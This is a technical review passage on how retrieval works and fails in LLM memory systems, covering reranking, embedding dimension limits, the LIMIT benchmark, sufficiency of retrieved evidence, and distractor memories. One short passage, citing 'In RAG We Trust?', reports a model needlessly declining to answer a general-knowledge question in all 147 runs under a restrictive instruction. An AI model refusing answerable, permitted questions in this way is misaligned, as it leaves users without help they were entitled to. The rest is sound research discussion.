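A system can write a better query before it searches. Sun and colleagues' TriMem has a language model work out what information the question requires and which keywords might find it. EverMemOS first searches with the question itself, has a model judge whether the results are sufficient, and writes new queries if they aren't.

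Both of EverMemOS's extra steps can fail. In one case, the user wanted to recall a decision about revising a plan, but the system treated this as a question about a stretch of time and searched for details of downloading, scheduling and setup. In another, it found that somebody intended to book campsites, judged this enough to answer whether the campsites were secured, and stopped searching. A plain search would have avoided the first error because it doesn't reinterpret the question.

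### What the reranker drops

The first search can find a needed record that still doesn't reach the answering model. In the REALTALK tests, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko used BM25, embedding search and links between messages to select 60 candidates. A small reranker with 0.6 billion parameters then read the question with each candidate separately and estimated the probability that the candidate was relevant. Only the ten candidates with the highest estimates went to the answering model.

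The search included 172 of the 327 supporting messages among the 60 candidates and missed the other 155. The reranker put 114 of those 172 in the final ten and ranked the other 58, about a third, too low to be included.

These losses in reranking limit how much a better first search can help. When the researchers added an index of short extracted facts, the number of supporting messages among the candidates rose from 172 to 188, but the number in the final ten after reranking rose only from 114 to 115. The losses don't prove that the reranker was harmful, because the first search's own top ten might have been worse.

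Part of the problem is that a message can look irrelevant when the reranker scores it alone. A story about a missed work commitment doesn't obviously answer a question about irresponsibility. These were all multi-hop questions, so some of the loss comes from having to fit several messages into ten places. But EverMemOS also ranked needed records too low, with a larger reranker and a wider range of questions. It merges 50 records from word search with 50 from embedding search and reorders them with a 4-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues traced some of its failures to needed records that this model left outside the top ten.

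### How many dimensions a search needs

Better training or better queries might fix all the faults described so far. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask whether some faults would remain no matter how good the training was, because a fixed number of dimensions limits what a vector can represent.

In one formal model, each of n records is represented by one unit vector, and every possible group of k records must be returnable. For each group, some question vector must score every member at least 2γ higher than every record outside the group, where γ is called the margin. Without a margin, rounding or a slight change in wording could reverse the order.

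The number of possible groups is the binomial coefficient C(n, k). The theorem states that a search with d dimensions can return all of them only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof works by packing balls into a larger ball:

1. Take two different groups, S and T. S has a record i that T lacks, and T has a record j that S lacks.
2. The question vector for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the one for T must score j above i by at least 2γ.
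3. Adding these two conditions shows that the difference between the question vectors, multiplied by the difference between the two record vectors, is at least 4γ. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the question vectors must be at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every question vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. Volume in d dimensions grows with the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small balls fit. Each group needs its own ball, which gives the limit.

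Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, which they consider typical in practice. For k = 10, the theorem then requires at least 23 dimensions for a thousand records, 33 for ten thousand and 52 for a million. For k = 1,000 and a million records, it requires at least 3,296 dimensions, close to the maximum of about 4,096 for embeddings in research use.

This result depends heavily on the margin. The first version of the paper did not include one, and without a margin, about 2k dimensions are enough for a store of any size, but the gaps can be extremely small. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, calculated the margin that a known construction of this kind guarantees. For 5,000 records and k = 10, their formula gives around 10^−80, which is far too small to survive rounding.

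The main result is more reassuring, because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. The largest margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), and a dimension proportional to k · log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. Some of the alarming figures therefore come from requiring an impossible margin, not from having too few dimensions. At k = 1,000, the largest possible margin is about 0.016, so no embedding of any size could achieve 0.1.

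The theorem hardly matters for a personal store. With 5,000 records, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, it requires 30 dimensions, and the embeddings that Yuan and colleagues used have 1,536. Practical needs are higher than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, they needed 19 dimensions before every pair among 100 records could be retrieved together, while the theorem requires 4. But extending the curve they fitted to such results gives only about 100 dimensions for every pair among 5,000 records.

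Suppose a question can be answered by only one record. If the question's vector points in the same direction as that record's, their cosine similarity is 1, and every record whose vector points in a different direction scores lower. A question vector that ranks the needed record first therefore always exists, and the search fails because the embedding model doesn't place the question close enough to the record.

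### LIMIT

To see how real models perform, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists fewer than 50 things that one invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, such as Hawaiian pizza, and has exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

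The table shows the average share of correct documents that each retriever found. The first four rows are single-vector models, which compress each document into one vector.

| Retriever | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
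| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

These are very poor results for such simple questions. Picking 20 of the 46 documents at random would find 43% of the correct ones on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them together with all 46 documents, so the task isn't hard for a model that can read the documents.

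BM25 does well because the questions and documents use the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and dropped below most of the single-vector models. Qwen3's score fell by 38.9%, so embedding search also depends on wording, though much less.

LIMIT does not demonstrate the theorem, because the models tested have far more dimensions than its small version requires. When the vectors were adjusted directly, 12 dimensions were enough for every pair among 46 documents. Three of the four single-vector models in the table have 4,096 dimensions, and Gemini's has 3,072. Scores rose with dimension when Weller and colleagues shortened the vectors, but shortening also discards whatever the model had stored in the removed numbers. They acknowledge that the small version points to other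 weaknesses.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the document vectors or the question encoder was to blame. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and, for each question, calculated a vector that ranked the known correct documents as high as possible. The result is a lower bound on what a perfect question encoder could achieve with the same documents. Across 20 datasets, the calculated vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents in nearly every case. The real encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

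Additional training did little to close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that share few keywords with their answers, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model found 98.2% of the correct documents for its training questions but 24.5% for new questions of the same kind. Wikum and colleagues also prove that, for one artificial task, a small network could embed every question perfectly, yet a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. The proof does not establish whether questions about people's lives are this hard to learn.

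Keeping the store small therefore does not prevent this failure, since most of these models struggled with 46 documents. The content of the records probably matters more than their number. Each LIMIT document lists dozens of unrelated likes that are encoded in one vector, and each question is about one of them. A paragraph that summarises a long session has the same problem, while a store of short facts mostly avoids it. The names in a store may matter as well. *With Argus Eyes* reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers can predict which ones.

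### What newer retrievers have scored

The best recent scores on LIMIT come mainly from multi-vector models such as GTE-ModernColBERT. These keep a separate vector for each token. To score a record, the system finds the record token most similar to each question token and adds up those similarities:

score(q, r) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · r_j)

Here q_i is the vector of the question's i-th token and r_j is the vector of the record's j-th token. "Pizza" in the question can match "pizza" in the record directly, no matter how many other likes the record lists. However, the index is much larger because it stores many vectors for each record.

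In October 2026, Wikum and colleagues reported that GTE-ModernColBERT, after fine-tuning on some of LIMIT's questions, ranked 99.8% of the correct documents for the remaining questions in its top two results. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model ranked only 6.8% of them there. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. They construct ranking tasks that require exponentially large single vectors but only moderately sized multi-vector embeddings. On ANDOR, a benchmark based on these tasks, fine-tuning helped multi-vector models substantially and single-vector models only marginally.

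At least one other dense model, NUMEN, has done well on LIMIT. Wizwand's *Retrieval on LIMIT*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists it at 93.9% in the top 100, level with BM25. So a high score doesn't require a multi-vector model, and it may show little more than skill at matching words.

The advantage has yet to appear on real conversations. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko tried a ready-made multi-vector model on 30 of the REALTALK questions, which have 82 supporting messages. Its candidates included 52.4% of the evidence, the same as their standard search, and its final ten included 34.1%, compared with 37.8% for the standard search. That difference of three messages is too small to count against the method. But a REALTALK conversation has only about 900 messages, and the standard search already used embeddings with 4,096 dimensions. The evidence the standard search missed was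 in everyday messages whose connection to the question often had to be inferred, and matching individual tokens doesn't do that.

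## When each retrieved memory is relevant but the set is not enough

One LongMemEval question asks how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The user ordered it on 5 February and said in a different session that it arrived on 10 February. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, traced how a word search handled the question. The search returned the message about the order and several others about photography, but ranked the message about the arrival too low to include it. The assistant's reply was about selling an old tripod. When a different search supplied both messages, the same answering model replied "5 days".

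The word search found a needed record, and the other records at least concerned the right hobby. Someone grading the results one by one would have found little to object to, but nobody could have worked out the delivery time from them. Each record can be relevant to the question even when the whole set is not sufficient to answer it.

### A distinction from evidence law

Li and colleagues take the distinction from legal scholarship, citing Richard Lempert's *The New Evidence Scholarship* (1986) and Michael Pardo's *What Makes Evidence Sufficient?* (2023). In court, an exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters to the case. The evidence is sufficient if a reasonable judge or jury could reach the finding from all of it together. Suppose a burglar climbed through an upstairs window. A receipt for a ladder is relevant evidence against the man who bought it, but fifty copies of the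 receipt wouldn't be enough to convict him.

Research on document search adopted the idea before research on memory did. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Hailey Joren and colleagues separate failures in which the retrieved text lacked necessary information from failures in which the model had enough information but didn't use it. The same distinction helps sort out competing definitions of retrieval failure. Yuan and colleagues test for relevance, blaming the answering model if the search returned at least one relevant record, whereas Deng and colleagues test for sufficiency, requiring the search to return everything the answer needs.

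Li and colleagues' formal definition amounts to this:

S(q, E) = 1 if a careful reader could determine the correct answer from q and the text of E, and 0 otherwise

Here q is the question and E is the set of retrieved records. For the shutter release, S is 0 for either the order message or the arrival message alone, and 1 for the two together. The definition doesn't depend on the answering model, so a set can be sufficient even if a weak model gets the subtraction wrong. It doesn't depend on the gold evidence either, so a later remark that the parcel took five days would be sufficient by itself.

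Li and colleagues estimate S using two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text, but not the name of the system that retrieved it. GPT-6 Sol settles disagreements. No humans labelled the same sets, so the accuracy of these judgements is unknown.

The results still show how far relevance and sufficiency can diverge. On LongMemEval-S, embedding search over the raw messages found at least one gold message for 82.2% of questions, compared with 64.8% for word search. The judges reversed that order. They rated the retrieved set sufficient for 38% of questions with embedding search and 48% with word search. (The paper labels these two methods A-Mem and Mem0, but neither version includes the notes or extracted facts that define those systems.)

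The exact rates may be inaccurate. All of the LongMemEval sufficiency rates in the comparison are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 500 questions, so they may come from a smaller sample. The sufficiency judges may also be strict. A separate judge accepted 68.6% of the answers based on embedding search, though it was instructed to grade generously. But strictness alone wouldn't explain the reversal, because the same judges assessed both methods.

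### Why separate scores don't add up to a set

In effect, a top-k search picks the k records with the largest total

Σ score(q, r), over all records r in E

This sum ignores how the records combine. The first message about the shutter release order is valuable and a second one that repeats it adds nothing, but two records with identical text always get identical scores. If the user talked about the order in eight sessions, those eight messages could take eight of the ten places, leaving only two for everything else, including the single message about the arrival. A better scoring model can't solve this as long as it scores each record separately, because a copy is as relevant as the original.

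Facts that link other facts cause a different problem. In the satay example, the record about the sister's peanut allergy matters only because Nora is the sister, which is stated in another record. A model that reads only the question and the allergy record can't determine whether the allergy record is needed. At best, it can infer that the record might be relevant because allergies often matter at dinner.

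Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *RippleMem*. Answering a question about a dinner plan also requires the guest's food restriction and the type of restaurant, both stored elsewhere, but a direct search may find only the plan. Their system starts from the first records it finds and follows links to others that have a similar meaning or share people, places or dates. Removing this step lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 87.1% to 83.1%, or about 62 fewer correct answers out of 1,540. This was the largest drop among the three components they tested by removal. The figure measures the accuracy of final answers, not how many missing records the links recovered.

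Li and colleagues report a more direct comparison for MRAgent, a system in which a language model explores a graph of cues, tags and content. On 81 LoCoMo questions, the full system found at least one gold record 88.9% of the time and returned an average of 2.4 records. A version limited to a plain list of messages found at least one 67.9% of the time and returned an average of 14.2 records. The graph may explain much of the difference, but the full system also had extra tools and extracted facts, so the comparison can't isolate the graph's effect.

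Lists can fail even when every member closely resembles the question. If a user has tried twelve restaurants this year and k is 10, no ranking of separate records will fit them all in. Shorter lists are also fragile, because the retriever has to find every member. If it finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding all m is

p^m

If a retriever has a 90% chance of finding each relevant record, and the searches succeed or fail independently, it finds the whole set 81% of the time for two records, 59% for five and 28% for twelve. Real searches aren't independent, but a retriever can still be good at finding individual records and return few complete lists. The user may not notice that records are missing, since a list of nine restaurants looks as complete as a list of twelve.

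### Chains and lists in MemFail

Two of the MemFail datasets test these problems separately. In Long-Hop, each question mentions only the first step in a chain of facts. For example, one user calls her mother whenever she sips morning espresso, plans a day trip after the call, packs snacks for the trip and takes scenic photos when she packs snacks. The question is what she ends up doing when she sips morning espresso. The first fact repeats the question's key words, but the last fact, which contains the answer, shares only "when" and "I" with the question. Garg and colleagues never put two facts from the same chain in one conversation, so the system can't find the whole chain by retrieving a single conversation.

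In Coexisting-Facts, the members of a list don't depend on one another. For example, a user mentions five kinds of yoga in separate conversations and later wants styles for a monthly yoga schedule. Only her remarks about hot yoga and restorative yoga contain the word "yoga"; the others are about vinyasa flow, yin and ashtanga. An embedding model should recognise all five as yoga, but it has to rank them all above every other memory in the store.

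Garg and colleagues tested Mem0, A-MEM, StructMem and a fourth system called SimpleMem. No system did well on both kinds of question:

- **StructMem** did well on Long-Hop but very badly on Coexisting-Facts.
- **Mem0** had the opposite pattern. Its language model stored the short preference statements accurately, but the system struggled with chains.
- **A-MEM** used far more tokens than the others, and its detailed notes reduced summary failures. They didn't improve the tasks that depend on retrieval.

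Most systems failed to retrieve all the preferences for Coexisting-Facts. With about 100 questions in each dataset, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% is roughly ten points either way, so small differences between systems mean little. The difference between StructMem and Mem0 is much larger than this margin.

Garg and colleagues attribute StructMem's success with chains to its graph of relationships between entities. This is doubtful because StructMem's builders describe it as a way to avoid such a graph. Its relational entries may have helped, or its periodic syntheses, which can combine related facts from different conversations into one record. If a synthesis contained the whole espresso chain, the search would need to find only one record instead of four. The experiment can't show why StructMem succeeded, because it compares complete systems that differ in many ways.

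Long-Hop's multiple-choice format can also hide missing evidence. Garg and colleagues made the wrong options unrelated to any fact in the chain. If the retriever returns only the fact about snacks and scenic photos, "take scenic photos" may be the only option that appears in the retrieved text. A model could choose it without evidence connecting it to espresso. The check for each needed record would still detect the missing links, so it is a better measure of retrieval than the share of correct choices.

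### Larger k and word-for-word storage

Garg and colleagues found that returning more records, the obvious response to an incomplete set, brought little improvement overall and in several cases lowered scores. When they raised k, the number of records returned, from 5 to 20, accuracy improved on the tasks where retrieval failures were common and changed little where summary failures were the main problem.

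Even the smaller setting, k = 5, had room for every needed record in these tests, since no chain has more than four facts and no list has more than five. Failures at this setting therefore happened because the retriever returned other records in place of needed ones.

Li and colleagues provide more detailed figures from 200 LoCoMo questions. They began with ten messages and kept adding the next-best matches from a text search for the original question. The complete-set rate, the share of questions for which every gold record was present, changed as follows:

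| Average number of messages | Complete-set rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5% |
| 18 | 57.0% |
| 26 | 60.5% |
| 34 | 63.0% |
| 40 | 63.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first eight extra messages, and the next 22 added only 6.5 points. Some of the gain may come from combining two search methods rather than from returning more messages, because the first ten messages came from an embedding search.

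The average also hides a large difference between question types. When the system returned 34 messages, over three times as many as before, the rate for single-hop questions rose from 41.3% to 71.6%, but the number of complete sets for the 33 multi-hop questions rose only from two to six. The judges rated nine of those 33 sets sufficient, so some questions didn't need every gold record, but the other 24 still lacked enough evidence.

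Another possible remedy is to store every conversation word for word, so that no detail is lost before the search. Garg and colleagues included a baseline that does this without a language model. It removed summary failures but made retrieval worse. They also found that accuracy on Coexisting-Facts could fall as records got longer, and they argue that large records "pollute" the embeddings. A similar problem could affect Long-Hop, because its conversations combine facts from unrelated chains. If a system stores such a conversation as one record, a single vector has to represent espresso, banana bread and every other topic in it.

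Part of the increase in retrieval failures may come from the order of the judge's checks rather than from worse search. Because of that order, the judge doesn't count a poor ranking as a retrieval failure when the record has also lost a detail. Word-for-word storage keeps the detail, so the same poor ranking now counts as a retrieval failure.

### Where complete sets break up

In their tests on REALTALK, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko counted complete sets of evidence as well as individual messages. The plain search's 60 candidates included the complete set for 50 of 108 questions, so more than half were missing evidence before the reranker began. After the reranker cut the candidates to ten, 36 questions still had a complete set.

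The researchers then built a more elaborate system, EviCover, in which a language model identifies up to four specific pieces of evidence needed to answer the question and searches for each separately. To judge whether someone behaves irresponsibly, for example, it might look for behaviour that affected other people and for an obligation the person didn't meet. The table shows both systems at each stage. In the last two rows, EviCover chooses from the same 120 candidates in different ways.

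| Stage | Plain search: messages | Plain search: complete sets | EviCover: messages | EviCover: complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All search results | – | – | 217 | 63 |
| Best 120 candidates | – | – | 207 | 60 |
| Best 60 candidates | 172 | 50 | 188 | 55 |
| Final ten, scored separately | 114 | 36 | 116 | 36 |
| Final ten, chosen as a set | – | – | 124 | 38 |

EviCover's extra searches found more evidence, but when the reranker scored each candidate separately, almost none of the additional evidence reached the final ten candidates. These contained two more supporting messages than before and no additional complete sets of evidence.

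The complete EviCover system left 70 of the 108 questions without a full set of evidence. For 45 of them, the searches did not find all the evidence, so no selection method could have completed the set. Some of these questions may have been impossible for a text search, because 33 of the supporting messages contain only media. Three more sets lost a message when the system cut the results to 120 candidates. The other 22 were still complete after that cut but became incomplete when the system chose the final ten.

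To measure how much better selection could help, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko used the gold labels to pick the best possible ten of the 120 candidates. This kept all 60 complete sets and 62.4% of the supporting messages, or about 204. The ten-record limit therefore excluded only about three of the 207 messages available. In real use, some answers will need more than ten records, but that was hardly ever the problem here; the system had enough room but chose the wrong messages.

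### Choosing the records together

EviCover's final step tries to choose the ten messages as a set. It first includes the highest-ranked message that the language model has cited for each piece of evidence, then fills the remaining places by relevance score. The model then goes through the other candidates in groups of eight and can swap in one message from each group if that message strengthens the evidence and the one it replaces is redundant. It can make at most three swaps and cannot replace the first five messages.

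Compared with separate scoring, this method raised the number of supporting messages from 116 to 124 and the number of complete sets from 36 to 38. The gain in messages is statistically significant, but the gain in complete sets isn't. A perfect choice would have added 24 complete sets, while this method added only 2. The limit of three swaps may be one reason, since it keeps the final set close to the original ranking.

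EviCover also used much more computation than the plain search to add two complete sets. It made about 17 additional language model calls per question and used about 24,600 more tokens, 81% of them on the final choice. That is 1.3 million tokens for each additional complete set. The average search time rose from 18 to 42 seconds. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko suggest training a smaller model to do the job, or using the method only when a lightweight test indicates that the set is probably incomplete.

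Li and colleagues tried more drastic selection. Their system starts with 50 candidates from an embedding search, lists the information the question requires and narrows the candidates to 20. A language model then picks the smallest group that covers the requirements. On LoCoMo, this group averaged 1.86 notes. The selection barely changed how often the system found any gold evidence. The share of questions with at least one gold record rose from 50.0% to 51.0% on LoCoMo, and the share with at least one gold message rose from 82.2% to 85.0% on LongMemEval-S.

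Those figures measure only whether a set contains at least one gold record, so they can miss the benefit when selection replaces a redundant record with a complementary one that completes the set. The share of sets judged sufficient rose more, from 36.5% to 42.5% on LoCoMo and from 38% to 48% on LongMemEval-S. The LoCoMo gain is only 12 of 200 questions, and Li and colleagues had used all ten LoCoMo conversations during development. They didn't look at LongMemEval-S until they had finalized the method.

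The test may also understate what selection can do. On LoCoMo, the system used the chosen notes to find ten original messages with similar wording, then passed those messages to the answering model instead of the notes. This step could bring back redundant messages or miss the source of a chosen fact.

Selection still can't add a record that isn't among the candidates. In the shutter release case, it left out the arrival message, as the word search had. When Li and colleagues added more searches, the share of sufficient sets rose to 63.5% on LoCoMo and 65% on LongMemEval-S, a larger gain than selection alone had produced on either benchmark.

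## What irrelevant memories do to an answer

Extra searches complete more sets of evidence, but they also return more records that the question doesn't need. How much harm these do depends on what they contain. Suppose the retriever in the satay example finds both needed records, the one about Nora and the one about the sister's peanut allergy. Three kinds of unwanted record could come with them:

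- **Unrelated records** have nothing to do with the question. The car's service in November is one.
- **Wrong-scope records** resemble a needed record but concern another person, project or time. The user may have a colleague, also called Nora, who loves peanut butter.
- **Out-of-place records** are true and concern the right person, but don't belong in the reply. Nora may have lost her job last month, which has no bearing on satay.

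### Half the store for one question

Most memory benchmarks grade only the answer, so a system can return much of its store and still score well if the answering model picks the right record. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) grades the returned records instead, using a test called PrecisionMemBench.

Of the 35 short records in the store, 23 are about programming, 7 are about writing and 5 apply everywhere. Each of the 89 cases lists records the system must return, records it must not return, or both. Some questions use abbreviations, some use a name that two projects share, and some use an old term for a decision the user has since changed. A system fails a case if it returns a forbidden record, even alongside the right one.

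The table shows seven of the 13 systems. Precision is the share of retrieved records that were needed to answer the question, and recall is the share of needed records that were retrieved. The last column covers 12 cases in which a conversation leaves a topic and later returns to it, and gives the share of retrieved records that come from the detour. In the main scenario, the detour lasts eight turns.

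| System | Precision | Recall | Share from off-topic turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Open Knowledge Format | 0.47 | 0.91 | 22% |
| Supermemory | 0.22 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Gbrain | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0% |
| Plain embedding search | 0.09 | 1.00 | 91% |
| Mem0 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 94% |
| A-MEM | 0.06 | 0.99 | 93% |

Every system except Tenure and Open Knowledge Format had a precision between 0.05 and 0.22, though most had a recall close to 1. Gbrain has a zero in the last column, but it also found none of the relevant records in those cases, so the zero isn't a success.

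These low precision figures mostly reflect how many records each system returned. When asked about the dependencies and failure modes of a login service, Mem0 returned 18 records, just over half the store. The question needed only two, so no search that returned 18 records could have scored above 2/18, or 0.11. Mem0 found one of the two and scored 0.056. When a question needs only one record, a system that returns 18 can score at most 0.056, which is about Mem0's average. A system can therefore rank records very well and still have low precision. In one of the session cases, plain embedding search ranked the needed record first but failed because it also returned all seven records from the detour.

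A system could avoid this by returning fewer records, but it would need a rule for where to stop. Gbrain's developers considered cutting the list where the scores drop sharply, but gave up the idea because the gaps between neighbouring scores didn't reliably separate right results from wrong ones. Flynt tried three embedding models, with 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and the larger ones didn't help, since all three had a precision of 0.09.

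Only Tenure, which Flynt also built, passed every case. The test rewards features Tenure was designed around, such as filtering by project and retiring replaced records, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other people's questions. Flynt also writes that a system called Hindsight returned 18 records without the needed one on questions with abbreviations and shared names, which is hard to reconcile with its listed average recall of 1.00.

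Flynt took steps to make the comparison fair. The code is public, the other systems ran with their documented default settings, and their developers could submit fixes and ask for reruns. An outside project, ctrl-memory, raised its score from 9 passes to 54 by adding hybrid search, tolerance for misspellings, and filters for scope and replaced records. PrecisionMemBench therefore seems more useful for finding missing filters than for ranking systems. The benchmark also stops before the answering model writes anything, so it can't show whether the 17 surplus records would have changed Mem0's answer.

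### How unrelated text can weaken a right answer

An unrelated record can make a model less likely to answer correctly, even if it doesn't suggest a different answer. It doesn't always cause an error, though. The model still answered the question about blood correctly despite the record about fortune cookies.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured this with unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers compared the score for "Berlin" before and after they put another sentence in front:

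| Added text | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The scores are logarithmic, so when the score of "Berlin" falls by 2.3, its odds against any word with an unchanged score drop to about a tenth of what they were. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score nearly as much as the false one about Munich.

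Kukreja and colleagues trace part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. When these heads attend to the unrelated sentence, they raise the scores of words connected with it and contribute less to the correct answer. Blocking about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. However, a lower score for "Berlin" doesn't make the answer wrong if "Berlin" still scores well above the other words. The researchers traced the mechanism in five open models with at most 8 billion parameters, the oldest from 2019, so such heads may matter less in larger models.

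Newer models have this problem too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a much larger model, found that performance on factual questions dropped 30–40% when irrelevant documents accompanied them. Training the model on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%, so a model can learn to ignore noise. The model tested was a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

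Sometimes the instructions do more harm than the unrelated text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from them. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction. Declining would be right for a question about the user's own life, because the model has no other source, but needless for a general-knowledge question such as the colour of blood. Telling the model to try its best anyway, as Yuan and colleagues did, makes needless refusals less likely but allows more guessing.

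### The right fact about the wrong person or year

Wrong-scope records are more dangerous because they contain something that looks like an answer. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 959 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask for a state's minimum wage on a particular date. One misleading passage correctly gives the wage for another year or state. A second falsely gives that same figure for the state and date in the question.

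The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage, so any switch to the misleading figure must be due to the text. The models switched this often:

| What the model received | True passage, wrong scope | False passage, right scope |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| The misleading and correct passages | 0.9% | 21.0% |

For these questions, a wrong-scope passage was a serious problem only when the correct passage was missing. A false passage still misled the models when the correct one was present, because the two directly contradicted each other. The models chose the false figure 38.1% of the time when it came first and 3.9% when it came second.

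A memory system can make a true wrong-scope record false by dropping its date. "The user had seen 27 bird species by March" stays true as she sees more, but without "by March" the record becomes false when she sees a 28th species. If these results carry over to memory, keeping the date should help the answering model choose between an old count and a new one.

Even a clearly labelled passage can mislead a model. On a sample of 200 questions, the models identified only 62.4% of the wrong-scope passages as inapplicable when asked directly. When they identified one correctly, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time if it was the only passage. Instructing the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present.

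Personal questions may well be harder than the ones in this test. The models had learned those answers in training, and that knowledge competed with the misleading passage. No model learned in training what Nora can eat. If the only retrieved record is about the other Nora, the only sign of the error is a mismatch that the model has to detect.

Garg and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in memory systems. They found that reasoning failures stay rare at k = 20, except on Persona-Retrieval questions that name the wrong person. One of these asks what kind of lamp Clara Schmidt prefers for detailed work, but the source essay describes a lamp in Yuki Tanaka's studio. With more profiles in the prompt, the answering model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person in the question, then answered based on someone else's habits. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the answering model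 rather than the four memory systems, which all still did well on the task.

The low counts on the other datasets are good evidence that GPT-5-mini, the main answering model, can usually find a short fact among 20 records. They are weaker evidence that distractors are harmless, because they exclude cases like Eldon's, where a needed record was missing and a distractor supplied the wrong answer.

### Distractors added to complete evidence

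*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests models on writing plans, summaries and analyses that combine several past sessions. The sessions cover study, personal finance, mental health, fitness and company filings. These tasks are harder than multiple-choice questions and short facts, which give a model a clear target.

In one experiment, they put all the evidence sessions in the prompt and shuffled in up to 40 distractor sessions. Similar distractors shared names and vocabulary with the evidence but served a different purpose, while unrelated ones came from other subject areas. Two LLM judges compared each answer with a reference answer written from the evidence alone, on a scale where the reference scores 100. The third column below is calculated from the differences the paper reports between similar and unrelated distractors.

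| Answering model | 10 similar distractors | 10 unrelated distractors | 40 similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 48.2 | 66.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.1 | 71.3 | 57.2 |

Similar distractors lowered scores more than unrelated ones for every model, and the first few caused most of the drop. The researchers estimate that one or two similar sessions were enough to cut the score by a quarter. Going from 10 to 40 similar sessions lowered Qwen3-30B's score by less than one further point and Qwen3-Max's by about six. Unrelated sessions also lowered scores, to between about 57 and 60 when there were 40 of them, so at that point the type of distractor made almost no difference for the two larger models.

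The size of the initial drop is doubtful because of how the experiment sets its baseline. For the condition with no distractors, the judge lightly paraphrased the reference instead of the model writing a new answer, so the score was guaranteed to be near 100. Qing and colleagues did this because a new answer from the same evidence would have been almost identical. But adding any session to the prompt can change which points a long plan includes and how it words them, and a judge may mark down some harmless differences. Part of the drop may therefore be ordinary variation. The comparison between similar and unrelated distractors is sounder, since both sets of answers are scored against the same reference.

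Qing and colleagues also conclude that poor precision did more damage than poor recall. This experiment can't support that, because every run included all the evidence.

*Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that distractors significantly reduced performance on multi-step questions, and more so as their number grew. Answers were best when the needed passages came at the end of the prompt and worst when they were in the middle. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that passages that each lead to the correct answer on their own can lead to a wrong one when combined. Labelling records one at a time as harmless or misleading is therefore not fully reliable.

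### Personal details that don't belong in the reply

An irrelevant memory can make an answer worse without making it false, a problem researchers call over-personalization. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the examples of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's earlier interest in facial surgery and an explanation of how language models work that opens with the user's taste in food. The first is intrusive and the second merely odd, but both answers would have been better without the memory.

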